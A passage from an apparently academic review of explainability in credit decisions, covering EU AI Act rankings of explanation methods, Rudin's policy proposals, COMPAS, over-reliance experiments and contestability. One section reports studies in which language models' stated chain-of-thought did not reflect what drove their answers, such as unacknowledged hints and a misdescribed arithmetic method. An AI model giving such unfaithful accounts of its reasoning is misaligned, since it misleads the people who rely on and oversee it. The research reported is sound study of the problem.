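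Auditors can detect some misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, and its new test always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one known attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post-hoc methods, however well designed, cannot certify that a model reasons fairly.

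Anyone who reads a scorecard can see whether race is an input, but they may not notice that a postcode is standing in for it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* says the best way to find systematic bias is probably large-scale statistical analysis, not explanations of individual decisions. A regulator would therefore have to compare refusal rates between groups whichever kind of model the bank used.

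### The stated reasoning of language models

A language model looks like an exception because it can generate reasons in ordinary sentences. Many models produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. A bank could use such a model to assess an application and then send the applicant the steps.

Barez and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether these steps reflect what produced the answer. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually gave that answer, though they would often have chosen a different one without the suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It combined a memorised estimate for numbers of about that size with a separate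 calculation, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

A loan assessment could go wrong in the same way. The model might give an application a low rating because of the applicant's spelling, then explain the rating with a sensible paragraph about debt.

The evidence has limits. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises several studies in which models trained to reason were more faithful than others, though far from perfect. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. But a model can keep writing long after it has reached an answer. A capable model probably doesn't need several paragraphs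 to decide on a routine loan, so this may be one of the tasks where its written reasoning is least reliable.

Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% relied on the reasoning being a true account of how a model works. They recommend continuing to use chain-of-thought for communication and monitoring, but testing its faithfulness before presenting it as an explanation.

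### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

Despite these problems, a bank with an opaque model has to choose some explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten of the most commonly cited methods by how well they suit three sets of duties in the Act. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it identifies only inputs that matter and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one.

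A legal expert on the team decided which properties each provision requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, an optional one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The properties fall into three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and a method's final score is the average of its scores for the groups that the provision requires. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so its final score is 0.80.

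| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations to affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information for deployers and human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

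Anchors finds a short if-then rule that almost always gives the same result as the model. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input. By the same formula, LIME would score only 0.40 for Article 86, mostly because it can give different results each time and is easy to manipulate.

Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings stayed the same. They didn't test the effect of errors in the methods' ratings, which seem the bigger risk. SHAP, for example, gets 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had made it produce misleading explanations. Its top marks for faithfulness apply only to exact values, and most software only estimates them.

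The scores only compare the methods and do not prove that any of them complies with the Act. The ranking also leaves out interpretable models used to make the decisions, so it doesn't show whether a bank would do better to use SHAP or replace its network with a scorecard.

### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin thinks the law should push organisations to replace the network. Under her first proposal, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. A company that sold an opaque model in such a case could be guilty of something like false advertising. Developers who could no longer charge for each prediction might receive a lump sum for building an interpretable model and releasing it publicly.

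This rule goes well beyond the British guidance, which asks organisations only to consider an interpretable model. Rudin expects it would rule out commercial models for predicting reoffending, and possibly credit scoring models. She warns that companies might stop building useful systems if the rule applied too widely.

The proposal depends on what "equally well" means. If the law required identical accuracy, a bank could keep its network because of a tiny difference that might be due to chance. A regulator would have to set a margin in advance, as the researchers in the heart disease study did. The regulator would also have to decide who does the testing, since a bank that wanted to keep its network could try one carelessly built decision tree and stop.

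Her second, weaker proposal would let organisations use opaque models if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers and regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of clarity. Rudin thinks this would also encourage organisations to make a proper attempt at an interpretable model, because anyone could criticise a poor one. That would work best if outsiders could test models on the same data, but a bank can't publish its customers' loan records. A regulator with access to those records could do the checking instead.

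Cost is a difficulty for both proposals. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that companies usually lack the expertise to build advanced interpretable models, so they must choose between basic ones, which perform worse, and ready-made opaque ones. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts with the right training, but replies that, for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time is cheaper than a flawed model. That may be true for society as a whole, but the bank pays for the analyst, while much of the harm from a flawed model falls on refused applicants.

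### Models too long or too obscure to read

Both proposals depend on officials being able to recognise an interpretable model. But as Lipton pointed out, a model from an interpretable family isn't necessarily readable. A rule list could have 300 rules, or a scorecard could have a line for "bureau variable 17 above 0.4".

Rudin answers that such models haven't met her standard. She notes that people can handle only about five to nine items at once, so a limit on length is often part of what makes a model interpretable. When a model has to be long, its form can still keep each reason short. With her set of refusal rules, for example, an applicant needs to see only one rule. In a falling rule list, the cases at highest risk come first and need the fewest conditions.

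An ordinary rule list is less convenient to explain, because if rule 40 decides a case, the full reason is that rule 40 applies and the 39 rules before it do not. If a bank quoted only rule 40, its explanation would be true but incomplete, since another applicant who also met rule 40 might have got a different result because of rule 12.

The problem is harder to avoid in neural networks. Madsen and colleagues point out that many supposedly interpretable networks are designed to be interpretable in only one part. Some use attention, which assigns a weight to each word's internal representation. The weights are easy to read, but an opaque earlier part of the network has already mixed information from different words, so a high weight on "unemployed" may not mean that this word mattered. A model's built-in explanation therefore needs checking too, unless people can follow every step from the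 original input to the output.

Obscure variables have no technical fix, so the bank has to replace them with ones it can describe in words, which may make the model somewhat less accurate.

### Different reasons from equally good models

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. This also creates a difficulty for her. If a dozen models would all have refused an applicant, but for different reasons, the reason given in the bank's refusal letter depends on which model the bank happened to pick.

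Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that made the same predictions. The study used SHAP to rank each model's inputs by importance. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type, and the large differences were between types, such as tree-based and linear models. In one example, two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was previous convictions in one model (38%) and age in the other (42%).

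This is partly because linear models can't represent combinations of features. If high debt matters mainly for people with new accounts, a tree-based model can learn this directly, while a linear model has to spread the effect over debt, account age and any related features, even with more data.

A scorecard's reasons are still a true account of the decision the bank made. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", not of the one correct reason why some people fail to repay. The objection also applies at least as much to opaque models, since the bank has to choose between them too.

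But the choice of model can change what happens to people. Suppose almost everyone in the bank's records who missed a payment also had high debt. A rule that refuses people for missed payments would then fit the records about as well as one that refuses people for debt. Either rule would refuse an applicant with both, but the reason and the advice on what to change would differ. An applicant with high debt but no missed payments would be refused under the debt rule and get the loan under the missed-payment rule. An honest reason for the refusal doesn't explain why the bank preferred that rule, so the bank should have to justify its choice of model as well.

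### COMPAS and the secrecy of simple models

A bank could choose a readable scorecard, justify it to its own board and still refuse to show it to anyone else. Rudin's main example of a simple but secret model is COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending.

She compares COMPAS with the three-rule list from CORELS. The two have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases, but the list is free, while COMPAS has an expensive software licence and may use social and economic information.

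People also have to type more than 130 factors into COMPAS. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms that long will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with only the three facts that the list uses. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS and have sometimes affected bail decisions. A defendant who can't see how COMPAS calculates the score will struggle to show that an error changed it.

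Secrecy also makes it hard to settle accusations against the company. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS. That model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin considers this a faulty post-hoc explanation, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may not use race at all. If the company had published its model, anyone could have checked whether it used race. But a score that didn't use race could still have treated black defendants worse on average, so publication would have settled only part of the dispute.

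Companies argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right things, people who try to raise it will become better borrowers, for example by paying off debt. This reply works well for debt, but not for every input. If the scorecard gave points for having few credit cards, an applicant could cancel some cards the day before applying and be no more likely to repay the loan.

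Rudin's first proposal would cover secret models as well as complicated ones, because she counts both as black boxes. A rule about complexity alone would not have covered COMPAS.

### Tested performance instead of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of medical AI can matter more than an explanation of how it works. He compares it to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it did. Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and that they can often achieve that in other ways. Scott Robbins raises a problem with requiring explanations: if people already know which considerations should count in a decision, they could write those into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

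If these philosophers are right, a bank with an accurate and fair network doesn't have to give anyone a readable model. Madsen and colleagues reply that fairness tests cover only the characteristics that someone thought to test and has data on. They describe a hospital whose hiring software accepted only people with programming experience, when the job was to type patients' details into a computer. Other software rejected candidates for a clerk's job if they didn't mention polishing floors. No standard fairness test would include either requirement, yet anyone who saw them would object. This also answers Robbins, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand.

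Accuracy tests can miss serious faults too, if the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" did well on its test. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's health. She notes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem. These cases show that developers should check what their models rely on, but not that the models have to be simple.

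A stronger reason for interpretable models is that many decisions combine a score with facts the model doesn't have. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to take this into account. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job needs to know how much income already counts in the score. Testing the model alone won't show how good these combined decisions are.

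Lending is also harder to test than medicine. A trial can give a drug to some patients and not to others, then follow both groups. A bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to, so it can't find out how many refused applicants would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. Its evidence is therefore weakest for the people who will ask for an explanation.

The case for relying on tests is therefore strongest in a field like medical diagnosis, where doctors can eventually check most results and both the patient and the hospital want an accurate answer. In lending, a refused applicant may not want the same thing as the bank. Even a network with an excellent overall record will refuse some people who would have repaid, and that record doesn't help them contest the decision.

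## What explanations do for the people who read them

The guidelines assume that an explanation helps people understand a decision better, and that they can then check or challenge it. Neither a readable model nor a faithful post-hoc explanation guarantees this, because understanding also depends on who writes the explanation and who reads it. Researchers have tested both groups, and most of the results are discouraging.

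### Developers as authors

In many software projects, a developer decides what an explanation contains. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) ran two controlled experiments, reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, to test how well developers do this and whether a written policy helps. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and 63% had already done data science in a job, an internship or research.

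The participants designed explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device's neural network uses photographs of the eye and the patient's age and gender to rate the disease from 0 to 4. Each participant had to write a general account of the system, like a handbook, and an explanation of a single result. Before starting, they had lectures and a lab session on explanation methods. The task was meant to take about eight hours.

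In the first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions had one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and the long ones added a list of specific requirements. The stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, and some versions gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which didn't affect their grades. The researchers then checked the work against nine requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13).

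The version of the policy made little difference. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their version required it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, although the first sentence of every version required this. Many also claimed to have met requirements they plainly hadn't met.

In the second experiment, 70 students from another semester all received the long list of requirements, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose on most requirements but stayed low on some. Only 20% stated which personal data the device had used for a result, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Only four explanations of single results met the reading level, and nobody met it in both documents. That test may have been too strict, because its formula uses the length of words and sentences, and the name of the disease alone has nine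 syllables.

Nahar and colleagues also judged whether a nurse or patient could use the explanations. In the first experiment, about 88% of the explanations of single results required knowledge of machine learning, and 86% still did with enforcement. Nearly half highlighted parts of the eye photograph without describing what those areas meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Others reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients, but didn't tell nurses to take more care with the groups for which it was less accurate. Enforcement clearly reduced only this last kind of fault, where the writer ignored how people would use the device.

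A few participants did much better. One told the patient the name of the disease, said it was serious and could lead to blindness, and urged them to see an eye specialist. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted explanations shorter than even the good ones. Another participant argued that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

The participants were students with no access to clinicians, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on patients. The second experiment also specified who the readers were, which may account for some of the improvement. But the second policy no longer required naming the responsible organisation, and compliance with that requirement didn't rise, so enforcement probably caused much of the increase for the other requirements.

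All the participants had to explain a neural network. With a scorecard, they would not have had to deal with pixel values. But their most common fault was writing for other developers, and a bank's developer could make the same mistake when explaining a scorecard, for example by telling an applicant about log-odds.

### Clear models and their mistakes

A bank with a very simple model could avoid some of this trouble by showing people the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how people use such a model in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

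The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model that used two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers built the two models to make the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the test, so any difference in the participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

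In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, as expected from Lipton's idea of simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights. Following the predictions would have helped with typical apartments, for which participants' own estimates were less accurate, on average, than the model's.

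The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

The second experiment repeated the test with prices closer to the US average and got much the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those with a clear model were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people with the clear model again did worse, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

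Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked what was odd about the apartment because the weights gave them too much to look at. A later analysis of the first two experiments supports this, because people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the prices. A loan officer might similarly add up an applicant's points correctly but not notice that the income on the form has an extra zero.

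The participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar model, and a loan officer who used the same scorecard every day might do better. The readable model did help the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue it. Readability therefore helped people who studied the model in advance to look for weaknesses, but not people who had to judge one case after another. This supports giving a readable model to regulators and developers more than it supports giving one to every loan officer.

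### Reliance on wrong advice

A good explanation should help people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. If an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, it reduces under-reliance but may increase over-reliance.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people did a loan officer's task. Participants read ten applications and decided whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the advice of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots.

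| What participants saw with the advice | Agreed with the AI | Decided correctly | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 29% |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 89% | 67% | 23% |
| Chatbot that also brought up the participant's own reasons | 85% | 64% | 26% |
| Chatbot based on GPT-4 | 89% | 63% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant, but all four groups with explanations were significantly more likely to give up a correct answer. The group with the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations, so haste doesn't explain this result. The last column matters most to a loan applicant, because it suggests that an officer who had rightly decided to approve a loan would be more likely to refuse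 it if the AI's wrong advice came with an explanation.

Explanations can also improve decisions without helping people recognise an AI system's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People with explanations made more correct decisions overall because most of the advice was correct.

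Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This made them 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice, but 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises by about 2 points (0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1). If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, that share would have fallen by about half a point. A bank that tested explanations only while its model was working well might therefore miss the harm they could do after the model became less accurate, for example in a recession.

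An explanation may also affect who feels responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with abandoning correct judgements more often. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations, so the links with trust and responsibility are correlations, but they are still a worry for a bank that relies on its loan officers to take responsibility for refusals.

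Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled both groups, with or without explanations. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors went wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 76% for the public. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly.

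These are single experiments, and others have found benefits. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. On average, people who had an AI's advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so a bank can't expect to solve the problem by switching from SHAP to counterfactuals.

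### Accurate explanations that don't inform

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should decide who an explanation is for and what that person needs to know before choosing a method. Otherwise, a technically sound explanation may describe the wrong aspect of the model for its readers.

The four-line scorecard could fail in this way too. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that "debt above 40% of income" lowered their score by 2 points. That is exactly what the model computed, but the applicant doesn't know whether the bank counted their student loan or whether it used their income before or after tax, so they can't tell how much to repay. The bank's developers know these definitions so well that they may not think to write them down.

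*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey about an automated financial adviser, in which post-hoc SHAP explanations also failed to improve people's understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice.

People can overestimate how well they understand something, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. He and colleagues think it contributed to the over-reliance in their loan experiment. They compared the three factors that participants considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking, and the group with the GPT-4 chatbot matched the ranking less well than the other groups with explanations. That group was also the most likely to give up correct answers. A fluent conversation about the model seems to have persuaded people without teaching them what the model relied on.

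This makes trust a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. The correlation doesn't show that the trust was justified, though a company might take it as a reason to provide explanations. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people playing a loan approval game reported more trust and better understanding when they could explore counterfactuals interactively. These were self-reports, so the players may only have felt that they understood.

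Trust is often only weakly connected to understanding or quality when researchers measure them separately. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) tested how well people understood an explanation of an app that warns users about exposure to infection. Those who understood it better were no more likely to trust the app. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers, one of which was objectively better, and didn't always trust the better one more. Some who felt they knew the subject ignored the explanations.

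Understanding a model better should sometimes lower a person's trust in it. If an explanation showed an applicant that the bank's model was often wrong about people with new accounts, the applicant would have good reason to trust the model less, and the explanation would have worked.

### What affected people want to know

Most explanation methods explain why a model produced a certain output, but people affected by AI systems often ask about other things. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment building with mostly retired residents. Each person considered either a system that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people, and had to decide whether to adopt it. Before deciding, they could ask a researcher anything.

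Their questions fell into four groups: the data, the context of the system, how people would use it, and its technical specifications. Only the last group is about the model's workings, such as how a credit model calculates a score. The others might include where the bank got its records, why it introduced scoring, and whether an officer can ignore the score.

The questions also depended on how dangerous people thought the system was. Those who saw little risk asked how it worked, while those who saw a high risk asked what the organisation intended by using it. An applicant who suspects the bank introduced scoring to get rid of poorer customers would therefore learn little of interest from SHAP values or the scorecard.

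The participants felt more confident about their decisions after hearing the answers, but their understanding still had gaps. They had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they understood, and some preferred to rely on somebody else to understand.

Nahar and colleagues report similar priorities from their own research and earlier studies. People tended not to want detailed technical explanations because they expected not to understand them. They cared more about whether a model was involved, which data it used, and whether an outside body had audited it. Clinicians wanted the patient's handout to include the result, the personal data used, what to do next, and whom to contact with questions or doubts.

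The developers in the experiments often didn't say which personal data a result was based on or how to report a problem, even when their grades depended on it. Each would have taken a sentence or two to explain, and neither requires an interpretable model.

This evidence suggests that the bank's letter should cover the data and the contact person as well as the reasons. It doesn't show that people have no use for the reasons. The people Schmude and colleagues interviewed were considering whether to adopt a system, and someone who has just been refused a loan is more likely to ask why. People may also say that they don't want technical detail because they have only seen explanations they couldn't understand.

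### Conditions under which explanations have helped

Simple models can improve understanding in some settings. Schmude and colleagues cite an experiment on student admissions in which members of the public understood an algorithm better when they could see how it worked or interact with the explanation. A later study on car insurance found that interaction had the opposite effect. The experiments with apartment prices confirm the benefit of seeing how a model works, since people could predict the outputs of a clear model that used two facts much better than those of the other models.

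*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance on advice only if checking it becomes easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also cites an experiment on AI answers in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources helped them reject the incorrect ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports the same experiment and adds that both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask further questions.

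For the loan officer, the equivalent of a source would be the document behind each figure. The officer can't check a missed payment from a line showing only that it lowered the applicant's score by 3 points, but a link to the payment record would let them see whose payment it was.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Similarly, in the third apartment experiment, the clear model's disadvantage disappeared when people made their own estimates first. But this approach wasn't enough in He and colleagues' loan experiment. People decided on each loan before they saw the advice, and one of the chatbots prompted them to reconsider their own reasons, yet people still gave up most of their correct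 answers when the AI was wrong. Timing may explain the difference, because people in the apartment experiment estimated every price before they knew a model existed, while people in the loan experiment saw advice after each decision.

Warnings about unusual cases seem more promising, since they removed the clear model's disadvantage in the fourth apartment experiment. A bank could have its software flag applications that differ greatly from past ones, whichever kind of model it used. The software would still miss errors that don't make an application look unusual, such as someone else's debt listed on an otherwise ordinary form.

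Nahar and colleagues recommend training developers to consider their readers and testing explanations on those readers. The bank could do this easily by showing a draft refusal letter to a dozen customers and asking each why the applicant was refused, which data the bank had used and what the applicant could do next. Asking whether they found the letter clear would be less useful, because people often think they have understood an explanation when they haven't.

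## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A person refused a loan can seek recourse by changing something and applying again, or contest the decision by arguing that the bank should have approved the loan. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by what the applicant believes about repayment. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that they would probably have failed to repay and wants to become someone who would repay, while an applicant who contests the refusal believes that they would have repaid the loan.

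### One refusal and two remedies

Suppose the bank uses the four-line scorecard, which approves anyone who scores 0 or more. The applicant's file contains all four facts, so the score is −2 and the bank refuses. But the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. It belongs to another customer with a similar name.

| Fact | As recorded | If the applicant reduces the debt | If the bank corrects the record |
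|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Debt above 40% of income | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Account older than five years | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Steady income | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Score | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

"Reduce your debt to 40% of your income and you will get the loan" is a true counterfactual explanation and faithful to the scorecard, but it does not reveal that the applicant's record includes a payment that somebody else missed. An applicant who earns €40,000 a year and owes €18,000 would have to repay €2,000 to make up for that false entry, which would stay on file. Their new score of 0 would be the lowest that the bank accepts. If they then lost their steady income, the bank would refuse them again, though it would still grant the loan if their record were correct.

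It is also true that the bank would have approved the loan if there had been no missed payment. This counterfactual would alert the applicant to the mistake. But software designed for recourse might well leave it out, because such software looks for changes that a person can make, and nobody can now pay an old bill on time.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the same conflict in cases of discrimination. People can't easily change their race, gender or age, so counterfactuals about these traits are useless for recourse, but one about race could be the best evidence for a complaint. Huang and Grote conclude that nobody should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes. They add that recourse assumes cooperation, while contesting a decision puts the two sides at odds because an organisation that admits a mistake may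 lose trust or face a claim. A bank that can choose between the two true statements therefore has a reason to send the one about debt.

### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives an influential moral argument that organisations owe people explanations. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

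Vredenburgh describes an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an organisation's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Recourse is part of planning, and contesting a decision is part of holding decision-makers to account. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important enough to support a right when an organisation has power over people who can't realistically avoid it.

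It is less clear that people need an explanation as well as evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test used in the applications. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, so he was able to contest the rejections with evidence alone. But most people don't have a lawyer in the family, and someone else with the same score might not have realised there was anything to challenge.

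Vredenburgh therefore wants organisations to give the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having it. For the scorecard, the bank would tell applicants that a recent missed payment lowers their score by 3 points and why the bank thinks it should. To plan ahead, people also need to know what generally helps borrowers repay.

This could be expensive, because a simple explanation may be too crude to use, while one tailored to each person would require a lot of work. Vredenburgh proposes letting organisations describe their rules in general terms and giving people free help from experts, such as the caseworkers who guide people through welfare systems. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

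Vredenburgh accepts general rules that are only approximately true of a complicated model. Such rules may be good enough for planning, but their inexactness is a weakness in an appeal. An applicant could prove that the rule in the bank's refusal letter didn't apply to them, and the bank could reply that the refusal was based on something else in its neural network. A bank that uses a scorecard can't reply this way, because the rule it states is the same as the model.

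### Replies to Vredenburgh

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that organisations can provide what this right demands. Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long borrowing history. The applicant may want to know why that matters. A long borrowing history might show how responsibly people use credit, or it might merely correlate with being well off, which would be a less fair basis for a decision. Taylor argues that an automated system has no reasons of its own, and that the company behind it often hides its reasons. A right to such reasons would also subject banks to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

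Much of this objection concerns opaque models. Taylor accepts that there may be no barrier in principle to finding out which factors made a difference in a decision tree or a system with few parameters. A readable model still doesn't include the bank's reasons for using those factors, but it at least lets an applicant ask about each factor. An applicant could not tell from the bank's overall outcomes that their file contains someone else's missed payment.

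Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right to one. The loan example partly supports them, because the applicant could find the false entry by asking for a copy of their file. But a bank's file on a customer may contain hundreds of entries, and a copy doesn't show which of them led to the refusal.

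Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. When decision-makers must discover the right criteria as they go, they argue, requiring these explanations makes decisions less accurate. Self-advocacy therefore can't by itself support a general right to such explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may justify detailed ones in particular cases. It is debatable whether this applies to lending. Repayment is a fixed goal, but the bank has to learn from data which facts predict it, and the best opaque models may do that better than a scorecard.

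Other philosophers reach conclusions similar to Vredenburgh's through different arguments. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration and that using an opaque system can breach this duty. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the public must be able to know about and challenge any power that governs it. Neither argument depends on whether a particular applicant would use an explanation well.

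### Three grounds for reversal

These arguments leave open what an applicant would have to show to get a decision reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding decision-makers to their own standards. They point out that most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the bank, and a bank should find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it sets a threshold, τ (tau), and lends when the probability of repayment is higher. This gives three decisions about the same applicant, which may differ:

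- **Ideal:** lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- **Warranted:** lend if p(x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true data and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data repays.
- **Actual:** lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

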